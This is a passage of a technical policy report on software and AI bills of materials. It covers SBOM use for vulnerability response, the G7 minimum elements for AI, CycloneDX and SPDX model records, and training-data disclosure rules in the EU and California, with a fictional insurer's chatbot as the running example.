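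However, such a notice depends on the manufacturer's diligence, and an SBOM lets the hospital ask about a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't mentioned. Hospitals could share the work of checking. If 1,000 of them own the same infusion pump, a single organisation could hold its SBOM, question the manufacturer and warn all of them. Fucci and colleagues cite a study that proposes something similar for software in general, with a publicly recognised agency that checks SBOMs submitted to a common system. The manufacturers' confidentiality terms would have to allow SBOMs to be shared in this way.

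### Faster attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. According to the group's figures, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*, disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group attributes the increase in exploitation more to attackers rapidly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks than to a surge in previously unknown flaws. It suggests that attackers may be using AI to identify flaws by comparing the corrected version of a program with the old one.

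This strengthens the case for SBOMs. Scanners can match a flaw to an SBOM as soon as the flaw is disclosed and the database has the product data, but not before. As React2Shell showed, customers have to finish searching for affected software before attacks begin, and they now have less time to do it.

A static list can keep up with new vulnerabilities when the software it describes doesn't change. If a hospital runs version 5.0 of a product for two years, an accurate SBOM for that version remains accurate throughout, and a program can compare it with the vulnerability database every hour. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST considers "periodic scanning, static prioritization, and manual remediation" increasingly inadequate, but a static list doesn't require periodic scanning. The argument that a static list can't keep up is much stronger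 for cloud software, where only the provider can keep the list accurate.

A faster search also doesn't help much if nobody reads the alerts promptly. If alerts rise in line with disclosures, a team that received 50 in January would have received about 106 in August, and at a false alarm rate of 92%, about 98 of those would be false. A search of SBOMs could identify an affected product within an hour of disclosure, but the team could still fail to prevent an attack on the third day if the alert was 60th in the queue.

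Customers can shorten the queue by starting with the flaws that attackers are using. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck puts their share of all vulnerabilities at a stable level of about 1.4%. That would be about 1,400 this year, far more than Google's 141 for the first eight months, presumably because the two organisations count exploitation differently. On either count, most customers would have only a few matches to handle each week. But a flaw counts as exploited only after attacks have begun, so some customers will be among the first victims. A team with time to spare should also check new severe flaws in products that attackers can reach from the internet.

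Repairs will probably not speed up as much as attacks. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that he would not yet trust AI to repair vulnerabilities in critical systems. Customers who depend on a supplier's update cannot speed up the repair, so they need to know quickly which products to isolate until the update arrives. On balance, faster attacks make SBOMs more valuable to customers who can isolate a product within hours, but a customer with nobody to read the alerts gains very little from an SBOM.

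## What an AI bill of materials contains

An SBOM can meet CISA's 2026 minimum elements and still omit the AI model inside a product. The elements apply to AI software, but CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code, and a model's weights are numbers. Training data is even easier to omit. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate, and Alder-Claims, the insurer's model in the earlier example, runs without the 50,000 questions and answers that Brook used to fine-tune it. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may need additional information, such as the contents of model cards and data cards (developers' descriptions of a model or dataset), but it adds no fields for this and refers readers to the G7 agencies' list. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, extends the SBOM to models and datasets.

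### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. The Italian and German cybersecurity agencies led the work, which fills in the group's outline in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group calls the record an "SBOM for AI" and intends it to supplement an ordinary SBOM. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48.

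| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | What Brook might enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself | Brook compiled it in March with a named tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system and how data moves through it | Customers' questions go to Alder-Claims, which consults a claims database |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training and limitations | Alder-Claims, fine-tuned from Alder-Base |
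| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin and sensitivity | Claims-QA, which contains personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that the system needs in order to run | The library that runs the model |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures and known vulnerabilities | Filters that block malicious questions |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security tests and day-to-day performance | Average response time |

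The group states that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements or standards. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the elements to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The list may still gain some force through contracts. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that voluntary security guidance often ends up in procurement rules, customers' security requirements and insurance questionnaires.

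The list is less useful for tracing a model's lineage than its length suggests, because lineage has no element of its own. It belongs under "Model description", along with the model's capabilities, limitations and the software libraries it depends on. Brook could write "answers questions about insurance claims" there and the field would look complete. Even if Brook named Alder-Base, a program searching thousands of records for that model's descendants would have to find the name in a paragraph of prose. The metadata cluster includes a more structured element, which can record that one component is largely derived from another, but the group defines it for software components and doesn't mention models.

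The dataset elements also don't include a version or date, so if Alder updated Crawl-24 every month under the same name, only the hash would reliably distinguish one month's data from the next. There is also no element specifically for linking a dataset to the model trained on it, so in a system with two models and three datasets, a reader might be unable to tell which model used which data.

The closest candidate is "Dataset dependency relationship", but the group defines it as the software used to create and maintain a dataset, and says it should also reflect derivation from another dataset. *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable version of the list, instead defines the element as the relationship between a model and the datasets used to train or test it, which would be a more useful field. It also includes a model's level of autonomy among the model's properties, although the group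 had decided against a separate element for autonomy. If careful readers interpret the list this differently, suppliers probably will too.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent models

The G7 group leaves the encoding to others, mainly the maintainers of CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common SBOM formats. CycloneDX has been able to describe machine-learning models since version 1.5, as Doerrfeld (2023), in *Leading SBOM Standard CycloneDX Now Incorporates Machine Learning*, reported. It treats a model as one more type of component. A short record for Alder-Claims could look like this:

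```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Alder-Claims",
      "version": "1.0",
      "supplier": { "name": "Brook" },
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "Alder-Base",
            "version": "2.0",
            "supplier": { "name": "Alder" },
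            "description": "Source of training data not disclosed"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "claims-qa" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "claims-qa",
      "name": "Claims-QA",
      "version": "2026-03",
      "supplier": { "name": "Brook" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" section names the base model, and the "datasets" line points to the entry for Claims-QA at the end, so a program can find both of Alder-Claims' direct dependencies without interpreting any prose. Crawl-24 is missing because, in this version of the example, Alder has not disclosed it. Brook has recorded the gap as a known unknown, but only in a free-text description, so a program looking for models with undisclosed training data could easily overlook it.

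Brook can link to documentation of Alder-Base instead of describing the model in full. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes a sample record for a text-to-speech model, in which the entry for the base model links to that model's own card and to a separate record of how its developers made it. If Alder published both for Alder-Base, a reader could follow the links from Alder-Claims to Alder-Base to Crawl-24, much as one software supplier's SBOM can point to the next supplier's.

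The format supports all this but requires very little of it. According to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, the documentation for a CycloneDX library, a model's entry "should" include a model card. CycloneDX has only two mandatory fields, so Brook could delete the entire list of components and the file would still be valid.

SPDX covers the same ground with a different structure. Version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) includes AI models and datasets, with a "profile" of fields and rules for each. Links are separate entries, each with a type, a starting point and an end point. To conform to the *AI* profile, a record must have exactly one link from each AI package to the licence that the record's author has concluded applies. The *Dataset* profile has the same rule for datasets. Much of the rest is optional. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to the fields, lists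 a model's type, limitations and energy consumption as optional. The AI profile therefore guarantees a licence entry but not much information about the model's weaknesses.

### Which fields belong in a minimum

Friedman and Leiserson welcome the G7 list as a catalogue of possibly relevant information, but argue that it can hardly serve as a baseline, the way the 2021 minimum elements did for software, when the G7 itself calls it "not mandatory". This argument is weak by itself because the 2021 elements created no legal duty either, and a buyer can write the G7 elements into a contract.

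Their stronger objection is that such a buyer would not know exactly what it was asking for. They give "security controls" as an example of an open-ended field. The G7 group's examples of these controls range from encryption and role-based access to "administrative measures", so one supplier could comply with a sentence and another with fifty pages. Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, made the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. He liked much of the list but found many of the clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations.

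Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list as a starting point for discussion. They separate the fields they consider foundational, meaning useful and achievable now, from those they think need more work before anyone can standardise them.

| | Foundational | Premature |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Name; version or date; location; integrity reference, such as a hash; sensitivity; licence; supplier; creator; supporting documentation | Underlying sources; parent datasets; country of origin; processing history |
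| Models | Name; version; identifiers; integrity reference; licence; supplier; original developer; parent models; supporting documentation | Role in the system, such as base model or adapter |

They also consider fields for a model's intended uses and security controls premature, because suppliers have no shared vocabulary for describing them. Even some of the foundational fields are hard to fill in. Very large or constantly changing datasets are difficult to hash, names are not unique, and heavy retraining or merging can make it hard to state a model's parents precisely.

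This list is better than the G7's for tracing lineage because it gives parent models their own field, but it treats a field for parent datasets as premature. Suppose Alder made Crawl-24 by filtering an older crawl in which someone had planted malicious pages. The foundational fields would connect Alder-Claims to Alder-Base, but an investigator who started from the older crawl would need the parent-dataset field to connect it to Crawl-24.

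Friedman and Leiserson want a minimum specification to include the origin and lineage of training data, with each gap stated as a known unknown, even though they expect many of the largest commercial developers to withhold this information as trade secrets. "Premature" therefore refers to standardising and automating the answers, not to asking suppliers for them. CISA's newer rule that authors must distinguish unknown information from withheld information would help here. A customer who reads that Brook does not know might ask Alder, while one who reads that Alder knows and is withholding the information learns that asking again may be pointless.

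There is a reasonable case for a broader list, because some attacks don't change a model's lineage. If Brook's chatbot sends customers' questions to an outside translation service and attackers take over that service, a list of parent models and datasets wouldn't help, but the G7's "System data flow" element would show the connection. The G7 group also recognised that knowing how autonomous an AI system is would help in judging the damage from a compromise. It didn't make autonomy a separate element, partly because countries may deal with it through safety requirements.

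Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU may have to record much of this information anyway. Morgan Lewis notes that the G7 elements overlap with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for such systems, including details of training data. A single broad record could serve both purposes, though the firm warns that companies may have to fill gaps between the two.

Friedman and Leiserson's reasoning also supports a long list. They hope that asking about training data will gradually shift norms towards disclosure, even if many suppliers leave the answer blank at first, and the same could be true of any other field. Asking works best, though, when a reader can recognise a refusal to answer. "Not disclosed" under data sources is clearly a refusal, while "industry-standard encryption and access controls" under security controls looks like an answer and gives the buyer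 almost nothing to check. The broader G7 list is useful to buyers with particular concerns, but a minimum that applies to everyone should favour fields where a poor answer is easy to spot.

### What 97,940 generated records contained

The best evidence on what AIBOMs contain in practice comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). They collected details of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free AIBOM generator on each, made by OWASP, the security organisation behind CycloneDX. The tool reads the model's public page and files, puts what it finds into a CycloneDX record and scores the record for completeness. It can extract only what the publisher has declared, so it misses any dataset the publisher doesn't mention.

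The score has five categories, and the tool calculates it as follows:

*category score = fields present ÷ fields in the category × weight*

*final score = sum of the category scores × penalty factor*

The weights add up to 100. A record loses 10% if it lacks two or three fields that the tool considers critical, or 20% if it lacks four or more. It loses another 5% if it lacks at least five fields from a separate group that the tool considers important. The mean final score was 54.31. Multiplying the average completeness of each category by its weight shows where the points came from:

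| Category | Weight | Average completeness | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The difference between 57.00 and 54.31 is 4.7%, so nearly every record seems to have incurred the 5% penalty and few the larger ones. The average record scored more than half marks with less than a fifth of the model-card documentation, the category that covers training data, limitations and risks.

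The required fields explain much of this. They are the name and version of the data format, and the record's serial number and version. All four describe the record, so the generator can fill them in for any model, even one whose publisher has written nothing about it. Filling them in earns 20 points before the penalty.

A record with the lowest completeness found in each category would have 100% of the required fields, 40% of the metadata, 71.5% of the basic information, 6% of the model-card documentation and 50% of the external references. It would score 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a 5% penalty, which equals the lowest score in the study. The highest score was 68.7, which 269 records reached, so a score of 54 was closer to the bottom of the observed range than to the top.

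The counts for individual fields are more informative than the score:

| Field | Records with the field | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 57,496 | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 211 | 0.22% |
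| Intended use | 0 | 0% |
| Information about training | 0 | 0% |

Almost every record had a description, but in all except 211 it was only placeholder text. The tool gave credit for it anyway.

The low counts are best read as what one tool could collect automatically, and publishers had probably written more. Model cards commonly explain what a model is for, so a count of zero for intended use across almost 98,000 models suggests that the tool failed to pick the information up. It may also have missed training information and descriptions. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. They inspected 100 records by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the tool's scores correctly, so the check doesn't measure how much the tool missed.

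Models that document one thing also tend to document others. Among models with a link to a research paper, 64.93% named their datasets, compared with 35.35% of the others. Nearly a fifth of the models (18,667) listed no licence, dataset or paper, and only 2.87% of those mentioned technical limitations. The study left out the millions of models with 100 downloads or fewer, for which the results may be worse. It also doesn't cover private models or commercial ones that run only on the developer's own machines.

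The most relevant figure for tracing lineage is the 39.35% of records that named a dataset. The fields that the study reports don't include the base model, although the researchers collected the base-model information that publishers had given on Hugging Face. Many of the 269 top-scoring records belong to quantised or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. The most useful fact about a copy is usually which model it came from, but the score doesn't seem to include that.

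SBOMs can also be valid and score well with little in them, but they can at least draw on the lock file that the build needs. A generator that reads a model's web page relies on what someone chose to write after training, and the model works equally well if they wrote nothing.

A record made during training would be closer to the lock file, because the software has to identify each file it reads. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that records the datasets, their hashes and the computing environment during training, then signs the result. Brook could use a tool like this when fine-tuning Alder-Claims, but it would reveal nothing about how Alder had trained the base model.

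Until such records are common, a buyer would learn more from checking a few specific fields than from an overall score. Brook's short record identifies the base model and the fine-tuning data, and lists the source of the original training data as undisclosed. It would probably help someone tracing a defect more than most of the 97,940 generated records would, even though it would lose marks on the OWASP scale for lacking a serial number, a licence and a statement of limitations.

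## Records of training data

Brook can describe Claims-QA fully because its own staff assembled it. Crawl-24 is harder for Alder to describe. Alder downloaded billions of pages, discarded most of them and combined the rest with text from elsewhere, so a buyer who learns only the name "Crawl-24" still knows little about what went into Alder-Base. Much of what a lineage record needs to capture happens during this processing, and later users cannot recover it, though Friedman and Leiserson considered a standard field for processing history premature.

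### From raw data to the training mix

| Step | What Alder does | What a record could capture |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Downloads web pages | The crawler's name, the dates and the sites visited |
| Licensing | Buys a publisher's archive | The owner, the terms and the expiry date |
| Filtering | Deletes spam, illegal material and badly written text | Each filter's version and settings, and how many pages it deleted |
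| Removing duplicates | Keeps one copy of each page | How similar two pages must be to count as copies, and which copy Alder keeps |
| Mixing | Decides how much of each source to use | Each source's share of the training text, and how often the model sees it |
| Adding synthetic text | Has another model write extra examples | That model's name and version, and Alder's instructions to it |

Software could record most of this automatically. A filtering program, for example, needs exact settings to run and could save them with its output. But training works equally well when the recorded licence is wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and compared their licences with the labels on popular hosting sites. It reported omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. The error rate presumably applies only to datasets that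 had a label, since the two rates add up to more than 100%. The sites may have improved since then, but a developer who copies a licence from one of them into a lineage record could still be copying a mistake.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a news article appears on the newspaper's own site and on a spam site that copied it. If Alder removes spam first, the newspaper's copy survives. If Alder removes duplicates first and keeps the spam site's copy, the spam filter then deletes the only remaining copy. If a record lists both steps without their order, a reader can't tell from it whether the article stayed in the dataset.

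The finished dataset doesn't show why a page is missing. Alder may never have downloaded it, or a filter may have deleted it. The original crawl doesn't reliably show which pages reached the model either. If Alder started with 10 billion pages and ended with 2 billion, an investigator who has the crawl but not the settings knows only that an average page had a one in five chance of reaching the model. To rerun the steps, the investigator would need the same filters, which are often AI models that the developer has since replaced, and the same random choices wherever Alder took a sample. The Olmo 3 team is unusual in disclosing how it got from its original pool of text to the final mix.

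### What a hash can identify

A hash suits Claims-QA well. Brook can compute one from the file, and anyone who receives a copy can repeat the calculation to confirm that nothing has changed. But if Brook corrects one typo, the new hash looks nothing like the old one, so comparing them shows that the files differ but not whether Brook changed one letter or every answer.

This is a bigger problem for Crawl-24. If Alder adds pages every month, it will have 12 unrelated hashes after a year, and nobody will be able to tell from them that most of the text stayed the same. The hash can also change when the text doesn't, for example if Alder compresses the files differently or reorders the pages. Size is less of an obstacle, since a computer reading one gigabyte per second could hash the Olmo 3 mix, which has about 6 trillion tokens and takes up roughly 24 terabytes, in under seven hours. But a single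 hash for a collection that large is useful only to someone who has an identical copy of all of it, and perhaps nobody outside Alder has one.

A better method is to hash every page separately and then hash the list of hashes. For 2 billion pages, the list would take up about 64 gigabytes. Alder could then compare two monthly versions and see which pages had changed. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) already combine many hashes into one this way in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, but for a model's outputs. Their format has a hash for the model file but only a description for the training data.

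Even page-by-page hashes match only exact copies. If an attacker's page displays the current date, an investigator who saves it a day after Alder did will compute a different hash and wrongly conclude that Alder never had the page.

### What each level of detail can answer

| Level | Example | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of source | "Public web pages, licensed text and user data" | Does the developer train on its users' data? | Did it use a particular dataset? |
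| Named datasets | "Crawl-24, March version" | Which models used a dataset that turned out to be defective? | Did a particular page survive the filters? |
| Individual documents | The address and hash of every page | Did the developer train on this page? | Did the page change how the model behaves? |

Tracing a defect requires at least the middle level, with version numbers, but other purposes need more or less detail. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified the least information that would serve each aim of disclosure rules. A description of the data is enough for a customer who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. A person who wants to know whether a developer used their name or book to train a model needs a way to query the training data itself, which no current policy requires. An auditor checking whether the data represents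 the population needs a large random sample or the full dataset. Even the full dataset wouldn't show whether the finished model is biased, because developers can correct for skewed data during training.

Outsiders can rarely check the answers by testing the model. A model that fails to reproduce a page may still have trained on it. Reproducing a passage doesn't prove that the model trained on it either, since Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word that were not in their training data.

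In June 2026, California legislators were considering AB 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often doesn't exist. This is a strong objection to listing copyrighted works, since nobody keeps a register of who owns every web page, but a weak one to listing the pages themselves, because the developer's software had to read each one.

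### The EU's two records

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to produce two records of training data. The first is technical documentation, which has to cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it. The developer hands this over only if the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, or a national authority asks for it. Companies that build the model into their own AI systems are entitled to a shorter version, but the Act exempts most free and open-source models from both versions. If Alder-Base is exempt, Brook will have to rely on the second record, a public summary of the training content, which the Act requires for open-source models too.

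The summary follows a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form in three parts, covering the model, its data sources and how the data was processed. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and the Act's preamble calls for it to be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It would therefore be unfair to judge the form as a failed lineage record, but it is the only public record of training data that EU law requires, and people tracing defects will try to use it.

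They will find several gaps. In the processing part, the developer describes how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Alder could therefore complete the form without mentioning its quality filters, its removal of duplicates or its data mix. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the form requires less detail about licensed data. Maynard, who compiled the published summaries into a dataset, found that they give the amount of data only in broad size bands. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, a company that modifies someone else's model must cite the base model but report only the data it added. That leaves a gap if the base model has no summary of its own. Blankvoort and colleagues found such a case in SmolLM3, a small model from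 Hugging Face, whose summary gave no details of the earlier model it came from.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). WilmerHale adds that the Commission will not audit the training content itself, though it can act on complaints and alerts from its scientific panel.

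### How specific the published summaries are

For months after the duty began, the largest developers mostly ignored it. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models. A month later, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries, including a Microsoft file that didn't mention the AI Act. There were 39 by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the same research group, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. Companies also released many new models in this period, but the timing suggests the prospect of fines mattered.

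Blankvoort and colleagues developed a scoring system with 242 questions, each worth full, half or no marks and weighted by importance. The "transparency" grade covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the "usefulness" grade covers how easily people can obtain and understand it. The website's grades for 64 summaries include these:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
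|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Only 15 of the 64 received an A or B for transparency, and none of the 15 came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. The file for Phi-4 is the Microsoft one from January. In it, Microsoft answered one question about data sources by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

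These grades measure how well a company completed the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria 3.2, an image model, has an A+ for usefulness, but a reader might still be unable to name any of its data sources. Its developer trained it only on licensed material, which the form asks relatively little about, and the researchers don't deduct marks for questions that don't apply.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers say they used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating the version. New versions of Common Crawl appear regularly, so the name alone doesn't identify which pages a model could have learned from. None of the developers had named the websites they crawled themselves, although the template calls for them. Some of the wording was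 also too vague to show what a developer had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a certain method of filtering illegal content.

Readers often can't tell which models a summary describes. Google published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that revealed differences within a family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures apply to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This saves work, but if someone later discovers a defective dataset, the summary won't show whether the developer added it before or after a given release. CISA's minimum elements avoid this problem for software by calling for a new SBOM with every release.

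*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scorecard, covers disclosure more broadly. Its researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the questions and added companies. The index also came out before most of the EU summaries, so it can't show whether they have improved disclosure.

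### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a summary of their training datasets before they offer a generative AI system to Californians, even for free. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that the law also covers systems released since January 2022 and counts fine-tuning as a new release if it materially changes how a system performs. Brook would therefore have to publish a summary for Alder-Claims if it let people in California use the chatbot.

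AB 2013 lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers can give estimates for datasets that keep changing, which is a sensible way to handle monthly crawls. The law is broader than the EU template on processing, since it requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data at all, and why. It requires them to disclose whether they used synthetic text, but no further details about it.

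California provides no template and requires only a "high-level summary", so developers can describe their data only by category. OpenAI's disclosure covers all of its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also dates the start of collection to around 2018. An investigator could not use the disclosure to link any dataset to any model.

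xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, considers even this level of disclosure unconstitutional. It sued California in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

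In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win (Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). xAI appealed, but developers still have to comply. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so its ruling will not settle whether the law is constitutional.

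### Does secrecy justify withholding the record?

The trade-secret objection is most convincing for the training mix. A rival that learned which sources Alder uses, in what proportions and after which filters, could skip many of the experiments that Alder paid for. The objection is least convincing for facts that competitors would assume anyway, such as the use of Common Crawl. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That may be true of a source that nobody else has thought of, but a developer could withhold that entry and publish the rest.

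Supporters of AB 2013 also question whether the training data can be a secret. CAIDP, an advocacy group, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI obtained much of its data from other people. This argument is only partly right, because a valuable selection of public material can be a trade secret. It is stronger when a developer withholds the name of a publisher that licensed its archive, since the publisher already knows about the license.

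The risk of lawsuits gives developers another reason to withhold information. Shen and colleagues observe that full disclosure under AB 2013 can expose a company to copyright and privacy suits, which could cost it more than breaking the disclosure law would. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the EU summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. This doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits caused the omissions, but competition would not explain them very well.

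Alder could protect its recipe by filing the full processing history with a regulator. The EU already handles technical documentation this way, and US law treats the SBOMs of medical devices similarly. Courts can also arrange confidential access. Shen and colleagues mention a US ruling that allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data. Confidential filing answers most of the secrecy objection, but Brook would depend on a regulator to notice a problem in the files and pass on a warning. Few government agencies employ people who could do that.

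Answers to specific questions would help Brook more directly. If researchers found planted pages in the March version of Crawl-24, Brook could ask Alder whether Alder-Base had trained on that version. A single yes or no would tell rivals almost nothing, but they could reconstruct Alder's list of sources by asking about the 10,000 largest websites one by one. A rule could prevent this by limiting the right to ask to customers and to datasets with a reported defect. Alder would also need a search that recognises near copies. Otherwise, it might answer "no" when its copy of a page differed only in the date at the top.

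At a minimum, Alder can mark each gap as a known unknown. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that developers state explicitly where they have no information or a field doesn't apply. Writing "withheld as a trade secret" reveals nothing to a competitor, so the secrecy objection doesn't apply. This label would let Brook compare Alder with a developer that names its datasets, if one offers a model good enough for the job. If none does, Brook can still try to negotiate a contract that gives it the right to ask Alder for the missing information.

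## Records of base models, fine-tuning and merging

Brook may never find out what is in Crawl-24, but it can record that it fine-tuned Alder-Claims from Alder-Base. If researchers later find a defect in Alder-Base, Brook's customers can see from that entry that the defect may affect them. Such entries are most useful when a model has passed through several companies, because each company may know only the step before its own.

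### Descent as a graph

These entries form a graph. Each dataset or model is a point, with an arrow to each thing developers made from it. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 13 kinds of arrow, including easily overlooked ones such as the use of one model to filter another's training data. The table covers five ways of making a new model from an existing one.

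| Link | What the record needs besides the parent |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The dataset and its version, the training method and the settings |
| Adapter | The same, and whether the adapter comes with a copy of the parent |
| Merging | Every parent, the merging method and each parent's share |
| Compression, by quantising the weights or removing some of them | The method, the precision and any text used to adjust the result |
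| Training on another model's outputs | The prompts, the dates and the resulting dataset |

Every link also needs the exact version of the parent and the name of whoever made the new model. Alder can't warn Brook's customers about Alder-Claims if it doesn't know that Brook exists.

In the running example, arrows lead from the public web to Crawl-24, then to Alder-Base, then to Alder-Claims. A second branch leads from Brook's past correspondence through Claims-QA to Alder-Claims. Suppose Brook publishes Alder-Claims. Another company, Cedar, merges it with Cedar-Legal, which Cedar fine-tuned from Alder-Base, and calls the result Cedar-Desk. The graph splits at Alder-Base and rejoins at Cedar-Desk. Cedar also publishes a quantised copy.

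Anyone who starts at Crawl-24 and follows the arrows will reach five models: Alder-Base, Alder-Claims, Cedar-Legal, Cedar-Desk and its copy. If Cedar lists only Cedar-Legal as a parent of Cedar-Desk, that search still finds all five, because Cedar-Legal also descends from Crawl-24. But a search for models descended from Claims-QA, which contains customers' personal data, would miss Cedar-Desk and its copy.

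The arrows should never form a loop, since a model can't be its own ancestor. Loops appear when a record uses one name for several versions. Hong and colleagues found that developers had trained some models, including Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, on the models' own output. An earlier version generated the text used to train a later one, so a record that names both versions has no loop.

Real graphs are much larger than this one. Hong and colleagues traced 15 families of models by hand from their developers' technical reports and found 2,778 links, with some ancestors nine steps away. The graph for Olmo 3 has 681 datasets, models and other sources, while the one for Anthropic's Claude 4 has 56. Claude 4 was not necessarily simpler to make, because developers of closed models, whose weights are private, disclose fewer of their sources. Even so, all but one of the open models had ancestors that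 the reports did not name.

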